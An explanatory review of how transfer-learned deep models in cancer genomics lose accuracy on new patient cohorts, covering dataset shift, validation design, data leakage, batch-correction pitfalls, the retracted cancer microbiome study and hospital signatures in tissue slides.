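# Accuracy of transfer-learned deep models on new patient cohorts in cancer genomics

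## Cancer genomic data, transfer learning and dataset shift

Cancer genomics is the study of tumours through the molecules in their cells, chiefly DNA and RNA. Researchers build models that use measurements of these molecules to predict, for example, which subtype of cancer a patient has or whether a drug will shrink the tumour. Many of these models are deep neural networks, which pass the measurements through many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, to make a prediction. Training a deep network usually takes more labelled examples than one hospital can supply. A label is the answer the model should learn to predict, such as a patient's recorded response. Developers therefore use transfer learning, in which they train a model on one dataset or task and reuse what it learned on another. They first pretrain the model on a large and usually unlabelled dataset, then adapt it to a clinical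 task with a much smaller cohort, meaning a group of patients whose samples one study or institution collected and measured.

A model's source is the data it learned from, and its target is the new data it is meant to be used on. Hospitals see different patients and laboratories handle tissue differently, so accuracy on the source can be a poor guide to accuracy on the target.

### Measurements from a tumour

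A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into messenger RNA, the template for a protein. The amount of each messenger RNA in a sample shows how active its gene was. *Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Classification Using Gene Expression Data* (Alharbi and Vakanski, 2023) describes the two main ways of measuring these amounts. A microarray is a slide with thousands of microscopic spots, each for one gene. Molecules from the sample bind to the matching spots, and a scanner reads the colours. RNA sequencing converts the RNA into DNA, reads millions of short fragments and counts how many came from each gene. Sequencing covers a wider range of expression levels and has been replacing microarrays, but many older cohorts exist only as microarray data. Either method produces a list of up to about 20,000 numbers for a tumour, one per gene. In a "bulk" sample, where the laboratory grinds up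 a whole piece of tissue, each number is an average over the cancer cells and any immune cells, blood vessels and normal tissue mixed in with them.

Laboratories find mutations by sequencing the tumour's DNA, often only the small part that codes for proteins, and comparing it with DNA from the same patient's blood or normal tissue. In DNA methylation, cells attach small chemical tags to their DNA that help to switch genes off without altering the sequence. An array measures the fraction of DNA copies that carry the tag at each of many thousands of sites. Tissue slides, the oldest of these data, are thin slices of tumour that pathologists stain and look at under a microscope. A scanner can turn the same slide into an image of a billion pixels or more. Developers try to predict mutations from slides because they are cheap and nearly every cancer patient has one.

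Laboratory processing affects all these measurements. A batch effect is a measured difference between groups of samples that comes from how they were processed rather than from biology. Alharbi and Vakanski note that microarray readings are sensitive to temperature, the decay of the genetic material and the step that amplifies it. Tissue slides vary in their staining. Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies*, cite CAMELYON17, a benchmark of tissue slides from several hospitals, on which standard models averaged 93.2% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on and 70.3% at others. Differences in staining and differences between patients each accounted for part of the gap.

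An invented example shows how a batch effect can cause misclassification. Suppose a model calls a tumour positive when its reading for one gene exceeds 5, and that positive tumours average 6 and negative ones 4. A second laboratory's protocol adds 1.5 to every reading, so negative tumours now average 5.5 and the model flags most of them. The patients are still in the same order, so a new cut-off would correct the problem. But if the target cohort mixes samples from both laboratories, some negative tumours from the second will have higher readings than positive ones from the first, and no single cut-off will separate the two groups. Real batch effects differ from gene to gene, and a deep network combines thousands of genes in ways that are hard to trace.

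The other difficulty is that cancer datasets often have far more genes than patients. In the public cohorts that Wang, Purucker and colleagues (2026) assembled for *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms*, the median size was 107 people. With 20,000 genes and 107 patients, even a simple linear model has enough weights to reproduce any set of labels exactly, including random ones. If no gene had anything to do with the outcome, about 1,000 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. Real associations can also be uninformative. Wang and colleagues point out that most randomly chosen sets of genes are associated with outcome in breast cancer.

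Pretraining is appealing because labelled patients are scarce, while hundreds of thousands of unlabelled expression profiles are available. A model can learn from these profiles which genes rise and fall together. A few hundred composite numbers may then replace 20,000 separate ones, leaving far fewer parameters to estimate from the hundred labels.

### Public collections

Most models in this field are trained or tested on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which two American institutes began in 2006. The National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA)* gives its size as over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 types of cancer. Every type has protein-coding DNA sequences, RNA sequencing, methylation arrays and slide images, so developers can link different kinds of measurement from the same patient. The number of cases per cancer is uneven, with 51 of cholangiocarcinoma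 (bile duct cancer) and 778 of ductal breast cancer.

TCGA is a selective sample of cancer patients. According to the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) Cancers Selected for Study*, the programme sought untreated primary tumours that had been surgically removed and frozen and were large enough to analyse. At least 80% of the cell nuclei in a sample had to belong to the tumour, a threshold the programme later lowered to 60%. These criteria exclude many patients for whom a prediction would be useful, including those whose cancer has come back after treatment and those who could have only a needle biopsy.

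The Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC) adds large-scale protein measurements. The National Cancer Institute released the consortium's combined dataset in 2023 and described it in *NCI unveils comprehensive proteogenomic dataset to help cancer researchers unravel molecular mysteries*. The dataset covers more than 1,000 tumours of 10 types, with genomic data, images and clinical records, and is a natural choice for testing a model built on TCGA.

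The Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO) is an open archive where researchers deposit their data, usually because a journal or funder requires it. It now holds more than 200,000 studies. About 90% of its data come from gene expression studies, according to the NCBI Handbook's *Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO)*. The cohorts differ in platform, processing and what researchers recorded about patients. These differences make GEO awkward to use but also valuable, because a new hospital's data will differ in the same ways.

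Drug-response models mostly start from cell lines, cancer cells that laboratories have kept dividing in dishes for years. Each record in a screen joins a cell line, a drug and a measured response. Zhu, Marlor and colleagues (2026), in *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction*, took their cell-line data from five public screens:

| Screen | Drugs | Cell lines | Drug and cell-line pairs |
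|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE) | 24 | 470 | 5,803 |
| Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal, version 2 (CTRPv2) | 494 | 803 | 282,745 |
| Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer, version 1 (GDSCv1) | 294 | 619 | 119,758 |
| Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer, version 2 (GDSCv2) | 168 | 539 | 53,893 |
| Genentech Cell Screening Initiative (gCSI) | 16 | 355 | 3,130 |

The cell-line column adds up to 2,786, but at most 883 of those lines are distinct because the screens reuse one another's lines. *Comparative evaluation of feature reduction methods for drug response prediction* reports that PRISM, a screen with a larger drug library, tested 4,518 drugs in 480 lines. The usual measure of response is the area under the dose-response curve, which summarises how many cells survive as the dose rises. Drug-response papers often shorten this to "AUC", which can be confused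 with the ranking measure of the same name.

Cell lines are poor copies of tumours, so even hundreds of thousands of experiments on them do not fully solve the shortage of labels. Zhu and colleagues note that long culture in flat layers alters the cells' molecular make-up, and that the dish lacks a tumour's mixture of cells, its three-dimensional structure and much of its surroundings. Organoids, small three-dimensional cultures grown from a patient's own tumour, are closer to the original but much scarcer, and Zhu and colleagues had 57 of them.

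### Four ways to reuse a pretrained model

The most cautious approach is to keep the pretrained model frozen. The developer runs each patient's profile through the model and fits a small classifier to the list of numbers it produces, called an embedding. If the embedding has 512 numbers, a logistic regression has 513 weights to learn, compared with 20,001 if it used the 20,000 raw gene values. Data from a hundred patients can partly constrain 513 weights. However, the classifier can use only the information kept in the embedding. If pretraining discarded a faint signal that matters for this one drug, the classifier cannot recover it, even with more labelled data.

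Full fine-tuning continues training all the pretrained weights on labelled examples of the new task. Zhu and colleagues did this with drug-response models, which they pretrained on cell lines and fine-tuned on part of their organoid data. Fine-tuning can recover signals that a frozen embedding lacks, but it can also fit the peculiarities of a small cohort, including its batch effects, because there are again far more weights than patients. Researchers use both approaches with foundation models, which are large pretrained models intended for many tasks. Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation, for instance, were pretrained on millions of single-cell profiles, and BulkFormer was pretrained on bulk samples.

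A third option is to use labels from other cancers. TCGA has only 51 cases of bile-duct cancer, too few to train a deep network to predict survival, but a developer can train first on patients with all 33 cancer types and then continue training on the bile-duct cases. This works to the extent that the same biology drives the outcome in different organs. However, survival and mutation rates differ so much between cancers that a model can look accurate on the pooled patients merely by recognising the organ, which does not help distinguish between patients with the same disease.

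In-context prediction dispenses with retraining. A fixed model reads the labelled samples together with the new ones and returns predictions directly:

ŷ_new = f(x_new; (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ))

Here each x is a patient's measurements, each y is a label, and the weights inside f do not change. The model must first be trained on many small prediction problems. Wang and colleagues trained their model, PRTS, on 6.0 million such problems, generated from 581,503 public RNA-sequencing profiles covering 20,010 genes. Some problems used the samples' recorded annotations as labels, and others hid a gene and required the model to predict its value. PRTS is not given gene names. Instead, each gene gets a new random code on every pass, so the model can use whichever genes a cohort has measured. Earlier in-context models such as TabPFN were built for general tables. Wang and colleagues point out that these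 models assume the labelled table and the new samples come from the same distribution, an assumption that matters when the samples come from a new cohort.

### Dataset shift

Write x for a patient's measurements and y for the label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. Dataset shift is any difference between that distribution in the source and in the target:

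P_source(x, y) ≠ P_target(x, y)

*Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) uses the same definition for combining medical studies. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

and the standard forms of shift come from letting one factor change while its partner stays put.

Under **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. TCGA's rule on tumour nuclei is a fair example. Suppose a hospital has no such rule and submits biopsies in which only 30% of the nuclei are tumour nuclei. TCGA's rule selected samples by a property that affects their expression profiles, without regard to outcome. A given profile therefore implies roughly the same outcome probabilities at the hospital as in TCGA, but the hospital has many profiles of a kind that is rare in TCGA. If a model had learned P(y | x) perfectly, its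 predicted probabilities would remain accurate. But actual models are approximations, as Pfisterer and colleagues observe, and a model fitted to one range of profiles can be very inaccurate on another.

Under **label shift**, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but the distribution of features within each class, P(x | y), does not. In TCGA, 22% of stomach tumours had microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA that can guide the choice of treatment. Among 1,000 patients like those in TCGA, a classifier that detects 90% of such tumours and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 198 correctly and 78 wrongly, so 72% of its positive results would be right. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where only 10% of tumours have the instability, it would flag 90 correctly and 90 wrongly. It would still detect the same share of unstable tumours, but only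 half of its positive results would be right.

Under **concept shift**, P(y | x) changes, so the same measurements go with a different outcome. In cancer, the obvious cause is a difference in treatment. Pfisterer and colleagues used data from lung cancer trials to train survival models on 2,857 patients from some treatment groups, then applied the models to 254 patients from others. By their criteria, the patients' baseline characteristics had not shifted between the groups, but the relation between those characteristics and survival had, so a user of the model could not have detected the problem from the inputs alone. Overall survival also shifted, as expected, because P(y) depends on P(y | x).

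The pure forms of shift are idealisations. When Pfisterer and colleagues moved from a clinical trial in lymphoma to patients in routine care, P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) all changed, whereas moving from lymphoma patients under 60 to older ones produced no shift that met their thresholds. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, consider mixed shifts the usual case in medicine. Their examples include the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, long known in oncology. When a more sensitive scan finds small metastases in patients who would previously have been classed as early-stage, doctors class them as late-stage instead. These patients are sicker than the others in the early stage but healthier than the others in the late stage, so average survival rises in both stages even though no patient lives longer. For a model that uses stage as an input,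 both the mix of stages and the meaning of each stage have changed.

Batch effects fit the second factorisation best. New equipment changes how the disease appears in the data but not how common it is, so P(x | y) changes while P(y) stays the same. Butler and colleagues call this anti-causal feature shift. Under the other factorisation, it usually changes both P(x) and P(y | x). Distinguishing it from a real difference between patients takes some investigation.

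### Measures of accuracy and kinds of validation

The most common performance measure in this literature is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data included 434 women with malignant tumours and 460 with benign ones, which makes 199,640 possible pairs with one woman from each group. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so it gave the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour in about 182,000 of those pairs.

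For survival, the counterpart of AUC is the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of survival a model predicts correctly, with 0.5 again as chance. If three patients die after 6, 14 and 30 months and the model misorders one of the three pairs, its C-index is 0.67. Some pairs are not comparable because follow-up ended too early to show who lived longer. A patient last known to be alive at 10 months outlived one who died at 6 months, but may or may not have outlived one who died at 14. Wang and colleagues rescale both measures, as 2 × AUC − 1 and 2 × C − 1, so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A score of 0.4 therefore corresponds to an AUC or C-index of 0.7.

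Doctors need a model to give accurate probabilities as well as rank patients correctly. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of relapse and 35 of them relapse, it is badly calibrated, however well it ranks them. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference by dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100. Women at extreme risk would then appear almost safe, but the AUC would still be 0.91. Label shift has a similar but milder effect, making the probabilities wrong while leaving the AUC intact. Authors nonetheless neglect calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of ranking and 36% with one of calibration.

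Each of these numbers depends on which patients' data were used to calculate it. Internal validation tests a model on held-out samples from the dataset used to develop it. For example, a developer with 107 patients might split them into five parts, train on four parts (about 86 patients), test on the fifth (about 21), and repeat until each part has been tested once. External validation tests a finished model on patients from a cohort not used to develop it. ADNEX was developed on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the AUC of 0.91 was measured on 894 women who joined a separate study between 2015 and 2019.

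Internal validation can mislead even without leakage, in which the model accidentally receives information about the test samples. The held-out patients went through the same hospitals and laboratories as the rest, so patterns that exist only there can raise a model's score. Wang and colleagues measured one such pattern in TCGA by making predictions for patients using only the site that had supplied the tissue. Their median score was 0.111 on their scale, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.56. This predictor is weak, but it uses no information about any individual tumour and would be worthless at a hospital outside TCGA.

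High accuracy on internal test data is common. Alharbi and Vakanski found several deep models that classified cancers from gene expression with test accuracies above 90%, but still thought the models' ability to generalise needed work. Anyone deciding whether to use such a model needs to know how much of its published accuracy it retains on new patients.

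## Checking what a reported accuracy measured

A published accuracy can change a lot depending on whether the test patients come from the same cohort as the training patients or a different one. Deng and Zhang, in *Associations of Normalization and Regularization with Machine Learning Overfitting in Cross-dataset Classification*, used gene expression and a few clinical facts to predict which lung cancer patients had died by the end of follow-up. Their best models trained on TCGA had an AUC of 0.89 on held-out TCGA patients and 0.65 on a cohort from Singapore. For the best models trained on the Singapore cohort, the AUC fell further, from 0.95 on held-out Singapore patients to 0.58 on TCGA.

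### What the developers held out

Splits differ in how much they leave the same on both sides. This table runs from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Unit held out | New in the test data | Still the same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Another piece, slide or image tile | Patients, hospitals, laboratory, assay, cancer type |
| Patients | People | Hospitals, laboratory, assay, cancer type |
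| Hospitals | Local population, tissue handling | Study rules, assay, cancer type, often the laboratory |
| Cohorts | Recruitment, study rules, usually the laboratory | Cancer type, often the assay |
| Assays | Measuring technology | Cancer type |
| Tissue types | The organ, or the step from cell line to tumour | Very little |

Splitting by sample is the weakest test. Two pieces of one tumour share most of their mutations and much of their expression profile, so a model can score well by matching a test sample to a training sample from the same tumour. Splitting by patient prevents this, and is a fair test for a hospital that builds a model on its own records and plans to use it only on its own future patients.

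Holding out whole hospitals tests whether a model works on tissue from different patients, collected by different staff. This can be done with existing collections such as TCGA, although all the hospitals in such a collection followed one study's protocol. An independent cohort usually follows a different protocol, but accuracy can collapse even when the protocol stays the same. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes a test for breast cancer based on RNA in blood platelets. The samples showed a clear batch effect by hospital. The researchers then tested two classifiers on 37 new patients and 36 controls from a single centre, with the same protocol for collecting, processing and sequencing the blood. The AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54, and both confidence intervals included 0.5.

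A change of assay, such as from RNA sequencing to microarrays, alters the scale of the readings and usually leaves some genes out. A change of tissue type is a larger change, but many users will never need a model that works across tissues. A clinic that treats only breast cancer, for example, can ignore poor results in other organs.

The order is approximate, because two cohorts from one laboratory may resemble each other more than cohorts from two TCGA hospitals do. A user should look for a test set that differs from the training data in the same ways that the user's own patients do.

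### Routes of leakage

All this assumes that the model was built without any information about the test patients. Such information can leak in at several steps, most of which look harmless in a methods section.

The simplest source of bias is a patient whose samples fall in both the training and test sets. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of samples to training. If a patient has two samples and one is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The problem is worse for slide models, because developers cut each slide into many small tiles. *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* describes the same bias in a dataset where some people had several recordings. Developers can avoid it by assigning all of a patient's data to either training or testing.

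Selecting genes before the split distorts the reported accuracy more. Suppose that 100 patients, 50 of whom relapsed, have readings for 20,000 independent genes that are unrelated to relapse. By chance, about 20 genes will pass a significance test at the 0.001 level, and for each of them the two groups' averages will differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. A researcher picks those 20 genes using all 100 patients, then sets 20 patients aside for testing. The relapse groups among those 20 patients will tend to differ in the same direction, because the researcher used their labels to choose the genes. Adding up the 20 gene readings, each with the appropriate sign, would give an expected AUC above 0.95 in the held-out patients, although the true value is 0.5. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the selection from scratch for each split, using only the training patients.

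Normalisation, which puts samples on a common scale, often uses statistics such as each gene's average across the dataset. If a developer computes these statistics before separating the training and test sets, the test patients influence the training data. The prediction for one patient also depends on which other patients were in the batch, a problem that *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* calls test-set bias. A clinic that receives one biopsy at a time has no test cohort to average over. The same article recommends testing on new batches rather than merging several batches and splitting the result.

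Preprocessing can make a model look more accurate than it will be on new cohorts, even without leakage. Deng and Zhang chose genes using only the training data and normalised each dataset separately. Gene filtering and normalisation together raised the median AUC by 0.12 to 0.28 within a dataset, depending on the method and the cancer, but by only 0.03 to 0.06 across datasets.

Batch correction causes a subtler problem when it uses the labels. Researchers often supply them on purpose, because if one batch holds most of the relapsed patients, subtracting that batch's average also removes part of any real difference between the groups. With the labels, programs such as ComBat can estimate the batch effect and the group difference together and subtract only the batch effect. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* how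 this goes wrong when the groups are unevenly spread over the batches.

In an invented example, one gene has no real group difference and no batch effect. Batch 1 has one patient who relapsed and five who did not, and batch 2 has five who relapsed and one who did not. Every reading is 0 except that of the relapsed patient in batch 1, which is 2 by chance. The difference between the batches is therefore 2 among relapsed patients and 0 among the others. The program averages these two estimates and lowers every reading in batch 1 by 1. The five patients in batch 1 who did not relapse now have readings of −1, and a rule that classifies anything below −0.5 as "no relapse" gets 11 of the 12 patients right. Before the correction, no cut-off got more than 7 right. Cross-validation after the correction cannot detect the error, because the held-out patients' readings were shifted along with the rest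 of their batch.

Larger samples do not cure it. Nygaard and colleagues measure the information that a batch holds about the difference between groups A and B as

ν = 1 / (1/n_A + 1/n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of patients from each group in that batch. In the example each batch contributes 0.83, or 1.67 in all. An analysis that forgets the batches after correction counts six patients against six, which gives 3. It treats the data as 1.8 times as informative as they are, and the ratio is the same for 1,200 patients in the same proportions. Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version. Correction with ComBat followed by an ordinary test gave 2,011 genes with different expression. When they put the batches into the test itself, they found 11.

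Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, measured how confounding between batch and group biases cross-validation of classifiers. They divided real expression profiles from a clinical trial into two artificial groups, added batch effects that coincided with the groups to varying degrees, and compared cross-validated performance with performance on separate data that had no batch effects. When no gene truly differed between the groups, cross-validation was roughly unbiased only if batch and group were unrelated, and the batch-correction method ComBat did not remove the bias in the other cases. When some genes did differ, cross-validation was a usable guide as long as batch and group did not coincide too closely.

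Test data can also leak through the choice of checkpoint, one of the copies of a deep model's weights saved during training. If a developer reports the checkpoint with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck. With about 130 test patients, half of whom relapse, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05. If 20 checkpoints all had a true AUC of 0.60 and made independent errors, the best would score about 0.69 on average. Neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but developers also try many learning rates, gene sets and architectures, and choosing among those by test score adds to it.

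Soneson and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures performance on patients not used to choose them. Deng and Zhang instead reported, for each model and normalisation method, the gene-selection thresholds that scored best on the test data. With gene expression alone, their best result within the Singapore cohort was an AUC of 1.000, which is better read as the highest score from a large search than as a forecast. They selected their cross-dataset figures the same way, so those are probably too high as well.

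Pretraining can leak test data into a model even when the labelled data are split carefully. Developers of foundation models gather expression profiles from public archives, which also supply many of the test cohorts, so the pretraining data may include the test patients' profiles. If the pretraining used no labels, the model has not learned those patients' outcomes, but it may still represent them, and their laboratory's batch effects, better than it will represent new patients. Pretraining with labels is a more serious problem, because a network trained to classify cancers on all of TCGA cannot be fairly tested on the same task with TCGA data.

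The advantage will vary with the model and the task, and a developer can estimate it by comparing accuracy on cohorts inside and outside the pretraining data. Finding the overlap takes work because archives do not always declare that two datasets share patients. When Wang and colleagues audited their own benchmark, they found that 34 of the 174 held-out cohorts were linked to cohorts used in development. The safest test cohort is one collected after the pretraining data was assembled, or one that never entered a public archive.

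### The cancer microbiome retraction

In March 2020 *Nature* published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, by Poore, Kopylova and colleagues. Sequencing a tumour picks up all the genetic material in the sample, including any from bacteria and viruses. The researchers took 18,116 TCGA samples from 33 types of cancer, kept the sequence fragments (reads) that had not matched the human genome, and counted how many matched each genus in a database of microbes. Classifiers trained on these counts appeared to distinguish most cancers from one another, even when the samples were blood. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the work was key to founding the company Micronoma and was cited 610 times.

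*Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023), an early critique, pointed out that each classifier separated one cancer from all the rest, which makes high accuracy easy to reach. Only 79 samples came from patients with adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a model that never predicted this cancer would be 99.6% accurate. Only 5 of the 33 classifiers built on the most strictly decontaminated data were significantly more accurate than a model with no information. The adrenocortical classifier was one of the five, but its most important feature was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects crustaceans.

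Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, then reexamined the sequence data and found two separate errors, the first in the read counts. Many human reads fail to match the reference genome, so millions remained in the supposedly non-human data. The database used to classify them left out the human genome but included some draft bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA, so human reads were counted as bacterial. In bladder cancer, Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues counted 36. A later recount of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, also found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

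The other error was in the normalisation, and it explains the classifiers' accuracy. In the raw data, the count for *Hepandensovirus* was zero in 17,624 of 17,625 samples and two in the remaining one. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore use a single cut-off to find 90% of the adrenocortical cancers with hardly any false alarms.

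Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether this happened generally. They extracted a part of the raw table in which every count was zero, replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values, and ran the original classification code on 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. The raw counts contained no information that could distinguish one cancer from another, yet the classifiers had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90. For 14 of the 32 cancers, they did at least as well as the published models.

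Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact step that introduced information about cancer type into the data, but Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, give a plausible account. The normalisation began with Voom, which takes logarithms. Voom adds a small constant, because zero has no logarithm, and scales by the sample's total count. This turns identical zeros into slightly different numbers. A second method, SNM, then adjusted these numbers for technical variables such as the sequencing centre. But the centres had handled different cancers. The University of North Carolina was the only source of data for ten types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, while Washington University had sequenced only four types. Adjusting for the centre therefore partly adjusted for the cancer, which made values that had held no information vary with cancer type. Centre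 alone cannot separate adrenocortical carcinoma from the nine other cancers sequenced only in North Carolina, but differences between the hospitals that supplied the tissue may have separated those ten. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer note that a difference of 0.006 was enough for the classifier to build a rule.

The original team defended the work in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that cancer type was not an input to the normalisation. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), a blog post that simulated how SNM can create a false disease signal, accepted the correction. The biological variable in the original work was sample type, such as tumour, blood or normal tissue. But sample type was correlated with hospital and sequencing centre, and adjusting for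 centre can introduce differences between cancer types even when cancer type is not an input.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues also trained classifiers separately within each sequencing centre. Classifiers trained on raw and normalised data had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar genera. This is good evidence that the raw counts contained some signal, but weak evidence against the artefact, because a mark that distinguishes centres disappears when all the samples come from one centre. It also does not explain why classifiers built from zeros were accurate.

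They found human sequence in only about 1% of the database's genomes and attributed most of the discrepancy in the counts to a newer human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020. The original team may therefore not be at fault, but the counts are still unreliable. Even a few contaminated genomes can match many reads. In one bladder tumour, adding the human genome to a database of *Waddlia* bacteria cut the matches from 197,811 to 174.

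As part of the defence, Sepich-Poore and colleagues ran a new analysis on cleaner data and still found differences between cancers. Some real differences are likely, since a tumour in the mouth will pick up different bacteria from one in the bladder. But according to the blog post, samples sequenced at a single centre still came from different hospitals and body sites, so even this result does not isolate an effect of the cancer. Some individual associations are solid. Zhu, Deng and colleagues cite papillomavirus, which remains the most abundant microbe in cervical cancer under the strictest methods.

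*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with all its authors' agreement. After experts reviewed the criticisms and replies, the editors wrote that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, Rob Knight, who led the research, said that the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions were true. By the time of the retraction, more than a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, on prognosis and drug response, in *Retraction Note* after they reran it with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce their results.

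Held-out samples offered no protection in this case, because the normalisation had marked training and test samples alike.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Even without any faulty correction, a model can also learn to recognise the hospital from the image of a tissue slide. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. They trained a network to identify the site, usually a hospital, that had supplied each slide. Its average AUC ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear-cell kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, which suggests that most of the signal came from how the sites prepared and scanned the slides. Standardising the colours did little to remove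 this signal, and the AUC stayed above 0.85 with every method they tried.

The embeddings of pretrained networks also contain this signature. *Biased data, biased AI* reports a test on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from DenseNet121, a network pretrained on non-medical images, identified a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. Accuracy was 86% with features from KimiaNet, which has the same structure but was trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides.

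Recognising the hospital matters because patients differ between hospitals. Hospitals draw on different neighbourhoods, receive different referrals and offer different treatments. Howard and colleagues found that cancer stage varied between sites in all six cancers, and three-year progression-free survival varied in four of them. Among the larger contributors to the breast cancer collection, only two supplied mostly patients whose disease progressed within three years, and only the University of Chicago supplied mostly patients with African ancestry.

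The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients relapse at hospital A and 20 of 100 at hospital B. A model that recognises only the hospital gives everyone at A a risk of 60% and everyone at B a risk of 20%. There are 80 × 120 = 9,600 ways to pair a patient who relapsed with one who did not:

- In 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs, the relapsed patient was at A and the other at B, so the model ranks them correctly.
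- In 20 × 40 = 800 pairs, it is the other way round and the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 4,000 pairs, both patients were at the same hospital. Their risks tie, and a tie counts as half.

The AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71, and the model is perfectly calibrated on these 200 patients. Yet its AUC within either hospital is 0.5, and it has no basis for a prediction at a third hospital. A random split of patients would not reveal this problem, because both hospitals would appear in the training and test sets. The hospital-only predictor that Wang and colleagues tried on TCGA was a milder case of the same problem.

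Howard and colleagues measured how much slide models depend on such shortcuts by training them to predict 58 characteristics, from tumour subtype to survival, under two kinds of three-part cross-validation. In the standard kind, a hospital's patients could be spread across the parts. In the other, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, those patients all stayed in one part, and an optimisation program chose the grouping of hospitals that best balanced the outcome. Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and by as much as 0.291. Of the 56 characteristics the models could predict under the standard split, 20 were no longer significantly detectable under the preserved-site split.

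| Characteristic | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *RNF43* mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three-year progression-free survival | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Accuracy fell less for characteristics that pathologists can see. It barely changed for oestrogen-receptor status or for distinguishing lobular from ductal breast cancer. Several mutations also remained detectable, including *TP53* in three cancers and *BRAF* in colorectal cancer.

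The drop of 0.069 probably has two causes. At new hospitals, a model can't use the shortcut, and the staining also differs from what it was trained on, which could lower its accuracy even if it had never used the shortcut. The Chicago slides provide some evidence of the shortcut. On those slides, models from the standard split wrongly assigned African ancestry to patients of European ancestry more often than models from the preserved-site split did, as expected if the standard-split models had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry. However, that comparison used only 20 patients, 3 of them of European ancestry. Some of the mutations were also so rare that chance could explain part of the drop in accuracy for them.

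Keeping each hospital's patients in either the training or the test data, but not both, requires no new patients. Howard and colleagues suggest doing this to identify predictions that are unlikely to remain accurate in an external test, though it does not replace that test. They cite published TCGA models of mutations, tumour grade, breast cancer subtype, gene expression and survival that had no external validation, or had it for only some cancers.

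### Questions to put to a paper

- What did the developers hold out: samples, patients, hospitals or a whole cohort? Does the test differ from the training data in the way the intended users' patients will?
- How many patients were in the test set, as opposed to slides or tiles, and how many of them had the outcome?
- Did gene selection, normalisation and batch correction come before the split or after it?
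- Did any correction use the outcome, or a variable that varies with it, such as the sequencing centre?
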